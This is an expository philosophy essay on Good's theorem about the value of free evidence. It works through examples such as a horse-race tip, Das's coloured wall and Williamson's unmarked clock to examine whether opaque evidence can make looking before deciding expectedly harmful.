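# When free evidence can be expected to hurt because we cannot tell what our evidence is

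## Good's theorem and what it assumes about evidence

Good's theorem is a result in decision theory that the British statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note in 1967. He showed that, under certain assumptions, the expected utility of deciding after a free observation is never lower than that of deciding now. Someone offered a free observation before choosing therefore has no reason to refuse it. Philosophers still treat the theorem as the standard explanation of why a rational person gathers evidence.

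One of Good's assumptions is that the things an observer might learn exclude one another, so that exactly one of them is true and she can always work out which one she has learned. Many observations are like this. For example, a chemist can see whether a strip of litmus paper has turned red. But some epistemologists hold that in ordinary perception a person often has evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. If they are right, a rational person can sometimes expect free evidence to make her decisions worse. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept that consequence or reject the account of evidence behind it.

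### A bet and a free tip

Ahmed and Salow explain the theorem with a horse race in *Don't Look Now*. You may bet $1 that a horse called Red Rum will win. You gain $1 if he wins, lose $1 if he loses, and gain or lose nothing if you don't bet.

Your credence that Red Rum will win is your degree of confidence that he will, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Credences obey the rules of probability, so if your credence in a win is c, your credence in a loss is 1 − c. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by your credence in the state that produces it. We measure utility in dollars for simplicity, but the argument does not depend on this. The bet has expected utility c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1, and not betting has expected utility 0, so you should bet if c is above one half. If c is 0.45, the bet is worth −$0.10 to you, and you decline it.

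Before you decide, a tipster offers you a free forecast. He will predict either a win or a loss for Red Rum. These two possible forecasts form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. You need some opinion about how reliable the tipster is, but you need not think him reliable. Suppose you think the two forecasts equally likely, and that Red Rum's chance of winning is 0.7 if the tipster predicts a win and 0.2 if he predicts a loss. The average is 0.45, which is the credence you started with, as the rules of probability require.

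When you hear the forecast, you conditionalize, which means that your new credences are your old credences conditional on what you learned. The credence in h conditional on p, written Cr(h | p), is Cr(h & p) divided by Cr(p). After a forecast of a win, your credence in a win rises to 0.7, the bet is worth $0.40, and you take it. After a forecast of a loss, the bet is worth −$0.60, and you decline it. Before you hear the forecast, listening is worth half of $0.40 plus half of nothing, or $0.20. Deciding now is worth nothing, so listening is better.

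With other numbers, the advantage of listening can be smaller, but it cannot become a disadvantage. If Red Rum's chances were 0.48 after one forecast and 0.42 after the other, you would decline the bet whatever the tipster predicted, so listening would neither help nor hurt you.

### The proof

The general argument takes a few lines. Let a range over the acts on your menu, h over the states that matter to the payoffs, and p over the members of the partition of things you might learn. Write a(h) for the payoff of act a in state h. If you decide now, you pick the act with the highest expected utility, so deciding now has the value

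V(now) = maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h) · a(h).

If you look first and learn p, you will pick the act that is best by your new credences. Your present credence that you will learn p is Cr(p). So looking has the value

V(look) = Σₚ Cr(p) · maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h | p) · a(h).

By the definition of conditional credence, Cr(p) times Cr(h | p) is Cr(h & p). That turns the value of looking into

V(look) = Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h & p) · a(h).

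Next, split up the value of deciding now in the same way. Since exactly one p is true, your credence in h divides up among the cells of the partition with nothing missing and nothing counted twice: Cr(h) = Σₚ Cr(h & p). Hence

V(now) = maxₐ Σₚ Σₕ Cr(h & p) · a(h).

The two expressions now differ only in the order of the maximum and the first sum. Deciding now means choosing one act for all the cells, while looking first means choosing an act for each cell separately. Let a* be the best act overall. Within any cell, the best act for that cell contributes at least as much as a*, because a* was one of the candidates. Summing over the cells therefore shows that V(look) is at least V(now). Schwarz describes this step in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* by saying that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

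Pettigrew (2024) states in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that looking is strictly better than deciding now if you give positive credence to learning something after which the act you would have chosen now is no longer among the best.

Ahmed and Salow illustrate the role of the partition with an analogy. A government that wants to maximize total income in the United States would do at least as well by giving each state the tax regime that is best for it as by choosing one regime for the whole country. Each state's income is then at least as high as under any uniform regime, so the national total is too. This last step works because everyone lives in exactly one state. If people had homes in several states under several regimes, adding up the states' incomes would not give the national total.

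### What "free" excludes, and what the theorem guarantees

Evidence is free when collecting it takes no money or time, forgoes no opportunity, and does not affect the events that the decision depends on. The theorem therefore does not imply that one should consult every accountant about a tax return, or read everything on a subject before writing about it. Pettigrew points out that when evidence is not free in the first sense, one can subtract the loss of money, time or opportunity from the benefit and compare the result with the value of deciding now.

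The requirement that looking not affect the events rules out some observations that seem free. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls a film in which Abbott has told Costello to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Asked one last time whether he is sure it is dry, Costello answers that he lit it a little while ago to check. In Schwarz's subtler example, you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography and may first read a summary of the novel's plot. Reading the summary takes almost no time, but it would spoil the novel, so you would rationally prefer not to read it. Schwarz presents this as a counterexample to the theorem. On Ahmed and Salow's reading it is not one, because they take "free" to exclude anything the agent regards as a cost, and having the novel spoiled is surely a cost.

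The guarantee is about expected value before you look, so listening can still turn out badly. In the Red Rum case, there is a 0.15 chance that the tipster predicts a win and the horse loses, in which case listening costs you $1. There is a 0.35 chance that he predicts a win and the horse wins, in which case listening gains you $1. Otherwise you decline the bet, as you would have without the tip. Listening is still a good policy, because it gains you $0.20 on average.

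True evidence can leave you worse off even when you respond to it correctly. In an example of Pettigrew's, you think it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy outside. Staying in is worth 8 units of utility whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy, an average of 7, so you plan to stay in. Then you learn that it is not raining. Going out now averages 10, so you go out. But it is windy, and you get 6 instead of 8. Still, if you could find out beforehand whether it was raining, you should. You would go out if it was sunny or windy and stay in if it was rainy, which averages a little over 9.3, compared with 8 for staying in regardless. The 6 units you would gain if it was sunny outweigh the 2 you would lose if it was windy.

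### The question Good was answering

Good was replying to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957 about the logical conception of probability, on which a probability is a fixed relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) gives the background. A horse called Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride him, and perhaps another relative to that fact together with much else that you know. Both probabilities are correct, so why should you bet by the one that takes in more evidence? Good replaced this question with one about choice: why should anyone make new observations at all? His theorem shows that she can expect to choose at least as well by making them. Good conceded that Ayer had asked about evidence you already have, but he replied that consulting your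 own records is a further observation, and a practically free one.

Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of Good's argument in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that he never published. As Skyrms describes the note, Ramsey considered how much you can expect to gain by acting on a credence of p in some proposition, and argued that the graph of this gain against p curves upward. A straight line joining two points on such a graph lies above the curve, so information that will move your credence to one of two values is worth having. For the Red Rum bet, the graph is a bent line instead of a smooth curve. It stays at zero up to a credence of 0.5, then climbs steadily to $1 at certainty. The tip will move your credence either to 0.2, where the graph is at zero, or to 0.7, where it is at $0.40. Halfway between those two points, at 0.45, the straight line joining them is at $0.20, which is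 the value of listening. Torsell also credits Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician, with a closely related argument published in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved a form of the result in 1954.

### The assumptions

Good worked within Savage's decision theory, and his proof needs five things.

- The agent chooses by expected utility, both now and after looking. Some people prefer a sure million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, but give up that caution once neither option is safe; Pettigrew shows that these "Allais preferences", named after the economist Maurice Allais, will in some choices lead them to turn free evidence down.
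- Her credences are precise, one number for each proposition. If her evidence supports only a range of probabilities and she picks the option with the best worst case, she may again prefer not to learn something, and Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, shows that what information is worth to her then depends on the rule by which she copes with the range.
- She updates by conditionalization, and she knows in advance that she will. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in her brain that will make her conditionalize on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and she would do well to skip the experiment.
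- Neither looking nor acting changes the states on which the payoffs depend, or serves as a sign of them. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly as a sign of how things already stand, because an agent who follows it may refuse a free look into a box on the ground that people who look usually find it empty.
- The propositions she might learn form a partition, and she learns the one that is true.

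The requirement that the agent conditionalize can be relaxed somewhat. Skyrms reports a result of Paul Graves that extends the theorem to observations that make a proposition more probable without making it certain, provided the agent regards the coming change in her credences as a legitimate way of learning. The assumption that the evidence forms a partition has received less attention. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the theorem's conditions as independence of states from acts, consistency over time and well-behaved prior probabilities, and does not mention the partition.

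Schwarz does mention the partition condition, and doubts that realistic learning ever meets it. Someone who reads the plot summary learns who the villain is, and also learns that she now knows this. If we include this second fact in each proposition she might learn, every proposition implies that she has read the summary, so together they omit the worlds in which she has not. This gap is real but mild for present purposes, because the propositions still exclude one another, and we can leave out the second fact when having the information doesn't affect the payoffs. Overlapping propositions cause more serious trouble, so the rest of the discussion drops only the partition assumption and keeps the other four.

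### Evidence without a partition

That requires a way of describing evidence that does not assume it forms a partition. In *Evidence*, Dorst uses what he calls a prior frame. It consists of a set of possibilities, or worlds; a single prior probability function, which gives every world positive probability; and an evidence set for each world, which contains the worlds your evidence leaves open if you are in that world. The rational credence at a world is the prior conditional on that world's evidence set. In a prior frame, then, you know how you ought to reason from any given evidence, and you can be unsure what you ought to think only because you are unsure what your evidence is.

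Das's *Externalism and the Value of Information* illustrates this with a three-world frame. You are about to enter a room and look at a wall, which you know to be crimson, rusty red or cardinal red. You can tell crimson from cardinal, but you cannot tell rusty red, which lies between them, from either. Your prior is 0.1 for crimson, 0.8 for rusty and 0.1 for cardinal. The frame can be drawn as a row of the three colours, with rusty in the middle and an arrow from each world to every world that your evidence there leaves open. Each colour has an arrow to itself, and arrows run both ways between rusty and each of the other two. No arrow joins crimson and cardinal.

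| If the wall is | your evidence leaves open | credence in crimson | credence in rusty | credence in cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crimson | crimson, rusty | 1/9 | 8/9 | 0 |
| rusty | crimson, rusty, cardinal | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| cardinal | rusty, cardinal | 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 |

Three properties of frames matter for the value of evidence.

A frame is reflexive if every world belongs to its own evidence set, which means that every world in the picture has an arrow to itself. Your evidence is then always true, since it never rules out the world you are in. The wall frame is reflexive.

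A frame is transitive if, whenever arrows lead from one world to a second and from the second to a third, an arrow leads directly from the first to the third. The wall frame is not transitive, because arrows lead from crimson to rusty and from rusty to cardinal, but no arrow leads from crimson to cardinal. Transitivity corresponds to positive access, the principle that if you should be sure of something, you should be sure that you should be sure of it. Suppose the wall is crimson. You should then be sure that it isn't cardinal. But for all you can tell it is rusty, in which case you shouldn't be sure that it isn't cardinal. So you should be sure that the wall isn't cardinal but unsure whether you should be sure of this, which violates positive access.

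A frame is nested if, whenever two of its evidence sets overlap, one contains the other. The wall frame is not nested either, because the evidence sets for crimson and cardinal both include the rusty world and neither set contains the other.

Evidence sets can be nested without forming a partition. In another of Das's cases, the wall is almost certainly red, but there is a small chance that it is white and lit by a red lamp. If it is red, your evidence after looking is that it is red. If it is white, your evidence leaves both colours open, because nothing you see reveals the lamp. This frame is reflexive and transitive, and it is nested because the smaller evidence set lies inside the larger. But the two sets overlap, so they do not form a partition.

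### Transparent, opaque and misleading evidence

Evidence is transparent if you can always tell exactly what your evidence is and is not. It is opaque if you can have it and still be rationally unsure that it is your evidence. In a prior frame, you are certain at a world w of exactly those things that hold at every world in its evidence set, E(w). So you can tell at w what your evidence is if and only if every world in E(w) has the same evidence set as w.

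Given that evidence is always true, it is transparent at every world exactly when the evidence sets form a partition. Suppose they form a partition, and take any world x that your evidence at w leaves open. Then x belongs to E(w) and, because evidence is always true, also to E(x). Two cells of a partition that share a member are the same cell, so E(x) = E(w), which is what transparency requires. Conversely, suppose that evidence is transparent. If two evidence sets E(w) and E(v) share a world x, then by transparency E(x) = E(w) and E(x) = E(v), so E(w) = E(v). Any two different evidence sets are therefore disjoint. Since every world belongs to its own evidence set, the sets also cover all the worlds, so they form a partition.

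Das divides transparency into positive access and negative access. Positive access means that you can always tell when your evidence rules something out, and negative access means that you can always tell when it doesn't. In the case of the white wall under a red lamp, positive access holds, but negative access fails when the wall is white. Your evidence then does not establish that the wall is red, and you cannot tell that it doesn't.

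Opaque evidence differs from misleading evidence. A tipster who wrongly predicts a win misleads you, but you know what he predicted. Someone who learns that it isn't raining and walks out into the wind likewise knows what she has learned. Good's theorem covers both cases. But someone looking at the crimson wall cannot tell what her evidence is. Her evidence is that the wall is crimson or rusty. If she could tell that this was exactly her evidence, she would know that the wall was crimson, because only a crimson wall gives her that evidence.

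This kind of ignorance can be expensive. Das supposes that after entering the room you will be offered a gamble that pays $100 if the wall is rusty and costs $450 if it is not. The gamble is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $450, or −$10, by your present credences, so you would turn it down. If you look and the wall is rusty, you learn nothing new and still turn it down. If you look and the wall is crimson or cardinal, your credence in rusty rises to 8/9, the gamble seems to be worth about $39, and you accept. So if you look, you will accept only when you are going to lose. Before looking, you give that a probability of 0.2, so the expected cost of looking is $90. Unless you can stick to a plan made beforehand, as defenders of "resolute choice" recommend, you do better to decide without looking.

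Good's proof fails here because, in computing V(look), he used Cr(p) as the probability of learning p. That is correct when you learn p in exactly the worlds where p is true. But the proposition that the wall is crimson or rusty has probability 0.9, while the probability that it will be your evidence is only 0.1, because you get exactly that evidence only from a crimson wall.

One could try to save the theorem by changing how observations are valued. Pettigrew notes that some writers, following Skyrms, value an observation by averaging the expected utilities that your later credences will assign to your later choices. The ordinary method uses your present credences throughout to average what those choices will actually bring you. The two methods agree when the evidence forms a partition, but can give different values when it does not. For Das's wall, the alternative method values looking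 at about +$8, because your later credences give the gamble positive expected utility whenever you accept it. Pettigrew prefers the ordinary method because of a similar case, and he seems right. You know before you enter the room that every gamble you accept there will lose, so your later optimism is no reason to go in. Das stipulates the structure of his case, but Ahmed and Salow argue that even a glance at an unmarked clock plausibly leaves one with opaque evidence too.

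## The case that looking can hurt: the unmarked clock

In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) asks readers to imagine an unmarked dial with a single hand that can point in any of a number of equally spaced directions. You must read it with the naked eye from some distance. Williamson used the example to argue that a person can know something even when it is almost certain, on her own evidence, that she does not know it. Ahmed and Salow later used the same clock to argue against Good's theorem.

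In their version the hand can point in 60 directions, which we can label 0 to 59, although the dial is unmarked. If the hand is at 52, you can reliably judge that it is from 51 to 53, but you would often be wrong if you tried to be more exact. The same holds at every other position. Ahmed and Salow suggest that your evidence is the strongest claim you can reliably get right. So if the hand is at 52, your evidence after a glance is that it is at 51, 52 or 53. If it is at 53, your evidence is that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

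In this frame, arrows run from each position to itself and to its two neighbours. The frame is reflexive, so your evidence is always true. It is not transitive, because arrows lead from 52 to 53 and from 53 to 54, but none leads from 52 to 54. It is not nested either, because the evidence sets for 52 and 53 share only two of their three positions, so they overlap but neither contains the other.

So you cannot tell what your evidence is. With the hand at 52, you can work out only that your evidence is "50 to 52", "51 to 53" or "52 to 54". Williamson gives the general argument. Suppose your margin of error is h positions on either side, so each evidence set has 2h + 1 members. The sets are all the same size and each has a different midpoint, so you have a given set as your evidence at only one position. Your evidence leaves 2h + 1 positions open, so the probability, on that evidence, that it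 is your evidence is 1/(2h + 1). That is 1/3 with a margin of one position, and would be 1/21 on a finer dial with a margin of ten.

You can look at the hand and correctly think "it is pointing there". Williamson sets such thoughts aside and considers only descriptions that pick out the position without using the hand. Thinking "it is pointing there" would not help you bet on whether the position has an odd number.

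### Two bets

A bookmaker offers you two bets on the clock, each costing 60 cents. ODD pays $1 if the hand is at an odd position, and EVEN pays $1 if it is at an even position, counting 0 as even. You can buy now, or look at the clock for free and then decide.

Before you look, your credence in each position is 1/60, so your credence that the position is odd is 1/2. Each bet returns 50 cents on average, for an expected loss of 10 cents. Buying both would cost $1.20 and return exactly $1. So if you decide now, you buy nothing, and your expected gain is 0.

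Now suppose you look, and the hand is at 52. When you conditionalize on your evidence, your credence becomes a third in each of 51, 52 and 53. Two of those are odd, so your credence in odd is 2/3. ODD now seems worth about 7 cents, and EVEN about −27 cents. You buy ODD and lose 60 cents.

| If the hand is at | your evidence leaves open | credence in odd | you buy | you get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
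| 51 | 50, 51, 52 | 1/3 | EVEN | −60 cents |
| 52 | 51, 52, 53 | 2/3 | ODD | −60 cents |
| 53 | 52, 53, 54 | 1/3 | EVEN | −60 cents |

The pattern continues all the way round, because the neighbours of an even position are odd and vice versa. You can work this out before you look, so looking is worth −60 cents and you should decline to look. If you were otherwise going to see the clock, it would be rational to pay up to 60 cents to have someone cover it. A loss is certain here, whereas in Das's case of the coloured wall it had a probability of only 0.2.

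The evidence here is always true, yet it always points the wrong way about whether the hand's position is odd or even. With the hand at 52, your glance correctly rules out 57 positions, including 29 of the 30 even ones but only 28 of the 30 odd ones. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* shows the effect more simply with a four-position clock, where a glance rules out only the position opposite the hand. If the hand is at 1, for example, you learn that it is not at 3. The position you rule out always has the same parity as the true one, so what you learn always counts against the truth about parity. The same two bets lead to a certain loss of 60 cents.

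The glance does this harm only for certain decisions. Suppose the bookmaker had instead offered a single bet that cost 60 cents and paid $1 if the hand was between 0 and 29, inclusive. After a glance you would buy it exactly when the hand was in that half of the dial, even at the edges, where your credence would be 2/3. You would win 40 cents half the time and otherwise keep your money, so the glance would be worth 20 cents. But Good's theorem covers every decision, so one harmful case refutes it.

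The width of the margin is not crucial either. Ahmed and Salow grant that it is vague in practice how much error still counts as reliable, but they hold that the problem arises for any fixed margin above a certain minimum. The bets do have to change with the margin. If your margin were two positions on either side, your evidence at 52 would be "50 to 54", which contains three even positions and two odd ones, so looking would make you more confident of the true parity. But if the positions were coloured in pairs, two red, then two blue, and so on round the dial, every run of five would contain two of the colour at its centre and three of the other. A bet on red and a bet on blue, each priced between 50 and 60 cents, would then guarantee a loss again. With a margin of h and blocks of h positions, your credence in the wrong colour would be (h + 1)/(2h + 1), provided that the blocks fit evenly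 round the dial. This gets closer to one half as h grows, so a wide margin leaves only a narrow range of prices that guarantee the loss.

### Why you cannot work out where the hand is

You know from the set-up that your evidence after looking will be "51 to 53" if and only if the hand is at 52, and that ODD loses if the hand is at 52. Why do you still buy ODD when you get that evidence?

To conclude that the hand is at 52, you would need to know that your evidence is "51 to 53". You know only that the hand is somewhere from 51 to 53, which is weaker because it leaves open that the hand is at 53, in which case your evidence would be "52 to 54". As with the crimson wall, if you could tell exactly what your evidence was, you could work out the truth, which here is the exact position of the hand. Ahmed and Salow think it implausible that anyone could learn something so exact from such a glance,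 however well she understood her own eyesight. Williamson's model assumes an agent who already knows everything that follows from what she knows, so she is limited by her eyesight, and better reasoning would not help.

With the hand at 52, your credence is 2/3 that it is at 51 or 53, where your evidence would support EVEN. So you are 2/3 confident that your evidence supports EVEN, yet you buy ODD because you are also 2/3 confident that ODD will win. This is coherent, because ODD wins in exactly those cases in which your evidence supports EVEN. Still, it is uncomfortable to do what is rational while thinking that it probably isn't. Williamson argues that such cases can be much more extreme, and that it can be rational for someone to do something even when it is almost certain on her evidence that doing it is not rational.

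### Where Good's proof fails

The proof goes wrong at the same step as in the case of the coloured wall, the step where Good weights each thing you might learn by your credence that it is true. You might learn any of 60 things from the clock, and your credence in each is 3/60, so the weights add up to 3 instead of 1. In the tax analogy, everyone has a home in three states, so the government counts everyone's income three times. Good's formula gives the glance a value of 20 cents, but the true value is −60 cents.

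The proof fails even with the correct weights. You have a 1/60 chance of getting each body of evidence, and with those weights the formula gives about 7 cents, which is wrong. The formula calculates the expected value of ODD given that the hand is at 51, 52 or 53, but you get that evidence only when the hand is at 52, and then ODD is the worst choice.

Ahmed and Salow accept that Good's premises entail his conclusion. They object that, by assuming a partition, he understood "making an observation" too narrowly, since a glance at an unmarked clock is an observation in the ordinary sense. Blaming the loss instead on the assumption that you know in advance that you will conditionalize would leave the theorem in equally serious trouble, because Good's proof needs that assumption too.

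### Can you always tell what your evidence is?

Ahmed and Salow discuss three objections. The most direct is that we can always tell what our evidence is, so their description of the clock must be wrong.

Ahmed and Salow agree that this is natural to think, but it conflicts with another natural thought, that a glance at the clock gives you the evidence they describe. They don't try to settle which to reject, and reply that they don't need to. Good's theorem is supposed to be a platitude, and it isn't one if it depends on a claim about inexact perception that is far from obvious.

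Williamson offers some support for their description. Setting a stricter standard for knowledge doesn't remove the problem, because it only widens the margin of error, and the argument works for any margin unless it is so wide that you learn nothing by looking. Treating evidence as something other than knowledge doesn't help either, if evidence about the hand's position has its own margin of error. This reasoning has no force against someone who thinks that your evidence is about how the hand looks to you rather than where it is, which is one way of defending transparency.

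Philosophers also dispute how much you can know about your own margin for error. Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, points out that Williamson's argument against positive access assumes that a person can know certain controversial principles about these margins. Several philosophers have rejected that assumption, including Salow himself, in a 2018 paper with Das. If you did not know how your evidence depended on the position of the hand, you could not foresee that a glance would mislead you about parity, and you would have no reason to avoid looking.

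So the reply to this objection shows, as Ahmed and Salow want, that the advice to look first rests on a disputed account of perception. It does little more than that, and it leaves open whether someone standing in front of the clock should look.

### Acting on beliefs you do not know you have

If we accept the description, then after the glance you don't know what your evidence is and so, knowing how the clock works, you don't know what your credences are either. Ahmed and Salow assumed that you would buy whichever bet was best by your new credences, but an opponent can doubt that you could do this without knowing what those credences are.

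Ahmed and Salow think this doubt rests on a mistaken picture, in which a rational agent first surveys her credences and utilities, then compares her options, and then picks the best. In their view, practical rationality constrains which choices you make given your beliefs and desires, and does not require you to know that you have them. Their example is the dog of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, which is following its quarry and comes to a place where three paths meet. It smells that the quarry did not take path A or path B, so it runs down path C. This was rational, and running down path A would have been irrational, even though the dog does not know that it believes the quarry took path C, and perhaps does not know that it has beliefs at all. Ahmed and Salow add that some philosophers of mind deny that anyone has beliefs. Such a philosopher cannot know what her own beliefs are, but she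 can still act irrationally.

An opponent could require only that you know which option you prefer. That would be enough to defeat the original example, because if you noticed that you preferred ODD, you could infer that the hand was at an even position, and you would buy EVEN instead.

Ahmed and Salow change the case to deal with this. You now see the hand for slightly longer whenever it is at an odd position. The extra time lets you tell exactly where the hand is, but it is too short for you to notice whether you got it. If the hand is at 53, your evidence is that it is at 53, and your credence in odd is 1. If it is at 52, your evidence is still "51 to 53", and your credence in odd is 2/3. You prefer ODD either way, and you know beforehand that you will, so you learn nothing from noticing your preference. You win 40 cents half the time and lose 60 cents otherwise, so looking is worth −10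 cents on average, while deciding now is still worth 0. Das also holds that the theorem can fail for someone whose preferences are always evident to her.

The frame of this variant is transitive. The arrows from 52 lead to 51, 52 and 53, and the only arrows from 51 and 53 lead back to themselves. So positive access holds at every position, and a philosopher who rejects Williamson's argument against positive access still has to explain what is wrong here, a point Ahmed and Salow do not mention. The harm comes from the failure of nesting, since the evidence sets for 52 and 54 overlap at 53 and neither contains the other.

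The variant also has a drawback. When the hand is at 52, you are 2/3 confident that it is at 51 or 53, and therefore 2/3 confident that your evidence settles its exact position, when in fact your evidence leaves three positions open. Some people will find it harder to believe that you could rationally be this wrong about your evidence than that you could be unsure of its exact limits, as in the original case.

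### Credence that peaks at the true position

The remaining objection is that, although looking rules out only the distant positions, you need not spread your credence evenly over the nearby ones. When the hand is at 52, you might be 0.8 confident that it is at 52 and 0.1 confident in each of 51 and 53. Your credence in even is then 0.8, so you buy EVEN and win 40 cents. The same happens at all the other positions, so looking helps you.

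You cannot reach these credences by conditionalizing on "51, 52 or 53" if you start with uniform credences, so the objection needs a different account of learning. Ahmed and Salow suggest Jeffrey conditionalization. On that account, an experience can directly change your credence in a proposition without making you certain of it, and you then adjust your other credences to fit.

They reply that the credences need not be so sharply peaked. Let y be your credence in each neighbour of the true position, so that your credence in the true position is 1 − 2y. Both neighbours have the wrong parity, so your credence in the wrong parity is 2y. Suppose both bets now cost c. Before looking, you will buy neither bet if c is above 0.5. After looking, you will buy the losing bet if c is below 2y. Some price meets both conditions whenever y is above 0.25, and at that price the winning bet will look too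 expensive. For example, if y is 0.3, the bookmaker can charge 55 cents. After a glance, you expect to gain 5 cents on the losing bet, so you buy it and lose 55 cents.

This requires your credence to be fairly flat over three positions and then drop to zero. Ahmed and Salow give two reasons to think this possible, though it may look contrived. First, you might have been forced to guess the position many times and found that you were right one time in three and never off by more than one position. Second, your visual system might have receptors tuned to each direction, with firing rates that form a bell curve around the true position, and looking might rule out a position when its receptors fire below some threshold. Suppose the receptors one position away fire at 80% of the peak rate. On a bell curve, those two positions away then fire at 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so a threshold of 50% rules out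 everything beyond the neighbours. If your credence in the remaining positions is proportional to the firing rates, each neighbour gets about 0.31, and you are certain to lose even at the original price of 60 cents.

Other plausible credences fail the condition. In *Rational Reflection*, Christensen (2010) describes Chloe, who looks at a similar clock with the minute hand at 21. Her credence is 0.3 in 21, 0.2 in each of 20 and 22, and 0.1 in each of 19 and 23, with the remaining 0.1 spread further out. She gives the true parity at least 0.5 and the wrong parity at most 0.5, so she would not pay more than 50 cents for the losing bet. Her evidence is still opaque. If she learns which credences are rational for each position of the hand, she will conclude that 0.3 is probably too high a credence in 21 and certainly not too low.

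Ahmed and Salow concede that when credence is as sharply peaked as in the objection, their example poses no problem for Good's theorem at any price. That is true of ODD and EVEN, but a different gamble does pose a problem, even with credences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. You lose $1 if the hand is at 52, win $10 if it is at 53, lose $81 if it is at 54, and otherwise win or lose nothing. Before you look, the gamble's expected value is −$1.20, so you decline it.

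| If the hand is at | the gamble pays | after looking it seems worth | you | you get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | $0 | −$0.10 | decline | $0 |
| 52 | −$1 | $0.20 | accept | −$1 |
| 53 | $10 | −$0.20 | decline | $0 |
| 54 | −$81 | −$63.80 | decline | $0 |
| 55 | $0 | −$8.10 | decline | $0 |

At every other position the gamble seems to be worth nothing and pays nothing. So the only effect of looking is that you lose $1 if the hand is at 52. At 52 you accept the gamble because you think you might win $10, and at 53, where you would win it, you decline because you think you might lose $81. The same construction works however sharp the peak is, as long as you give the neighbours some credence and rule out the positions beyond them, but a sharper peak requires higher stakes. If each neighbour got a credence of only 0.01, the prize at 53 would have to be over $98, and the loss at 54 over $9,600.

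Peaked credence therefore makes the harm rarer and smaller but doesn't remove it. Here the expected cost of looking is less than 2 cents. Someone with credences like these would do well to look before most ordinary decisions, but the theorem was supposed to hold for all decisions.

McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, raises a different worry about the credences in such cases. He argues that Christensen and the philosopher Adam Elga, who uses the clock similarly, ignore an accepted view that ideal agents are subject to random error but not to systematic error. The same complaint could be made about ODD and EVEN. Although your errors about the hand's position are evenly balanced on either side of the truth, your errors about its parity all go the same way. Ahmed and Salow could reply that you conditionalized correctly on everything you learned,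 and that you could correct the bias only by responding to facts about your evidence that you are in no position to know.

### What Ahmed and Salow conclude

Ahmed and Salow cautiously conclude that Good's theorem "is not platitudinous and may be false". They claim only that human vision could work like the clock, for all anyone can tell without investigating, and that nobody who advised people to look before they leap meant to exclude those who see this way. From the clock and a second counterexample, which uses Allais preferences, they infer that we should be no more confident in the advice than in the disputed assumptions about perception and rational choice behind it.

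The case for "may be false" is only as strong as the case for opaque evidence, and Ahmed and Salow leave open whether evidence can be opaque. They think weaker advice holds either way: a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can freely do so, even if she never learns the answer.

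## The view that evidence is always transparent

Good's theorem holds if evidence is always true and transparent, so the simplest way to keep the theorem is to deny that evidence can be opaque. Anyone who does this needs a different account of what you learn from a glance at the unmarked clock, and a reason to accept that account besides wanting to keep the theorem.

### Your best guess about the hand

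Robert Stalnaker suggested such an account in 2009, while defending his theory of conversation against John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow applies it to the clock and argues that evidence is always transparent. He and Ahmed leave that question open in their joint paper.

On this account, each possibility specifies both the hand's position and your best guess about it. Your eyesight is limited, so the same position can lead to different guesses, and different positions can lead to the same guess. The margin for error is the greatest distance between your guess and the hand in ordinary conditions. What you learn depends on your guess, and you can tell what you guessed.

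Suppose your guess is equally likely to be right, one position too low or one position too high, and is never further off. If you guess 52, you learn that you guessed 52 and that the hand is at 51, 52 or 53. You learn this exactly when you guess 52, so the 60 possible guesses give a partition.

The bookmaker's bets are now harmless. If you guess 52, your credence in odd is 2/3 and you buy ODD for 60 cents, as before. But now the hand really is at 51 or 53 two times in three, so you win that often and lose only when your guess is exactly right. Looking is worth about 7 cents, the figure that Good's formula wrongly gave for Ahmed and Salow's clock.

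Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*, work out a formal model of this kind for temperature. Each world in the model pairs a real temperature with an apparent one. Suppose the margin is 5 degrees and it feels like 70. If the real temperature is anywhere from 65 to 75, you know that it is in that range and nothing stronger. In Williamson's rival model, you know less whenever appearance and reality differ. If it feels like 70 and is really 69, you cannot rule out 64.

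Cohen and Comesaña find that result hard to believe. Suppose you go outside, it feels like 70 degrees, and you tell a friend indoors that it is at least 65. She then learns from a thermometer that it is 69. On Williamson's model, you did not know that it was at least 65.

Cohen and Comesaña's model gives a partition only while errors stay within the margin. If the temperature feels like 70 but is really 60, your evidence leaves open everything from 60 to 75, and you cannot tell that you are in this unlucky situation. They accept this because they want to defend only positive access, but it matters for Good's theorem. Suppose you know that it will feel like 70 and that the real temperature is 60, 70 or 80. Your evidence will leave open 60 and 70 if it is 60, only 70 if it is 70, and 70 and 80 if it is 80. This is the same pattern as in the variant of the clock where you see the hand for longer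 at odd positions, and in that variant you lose 10 cents on average by looking.

So the redescription saves the theorem only with a further assumption. One could assume that you know beforehand that conditions are ordinary, as Salow does for the clock, or that your evidence is only about how warm it feels, never about the temperature itself.

### Objections to the redescription

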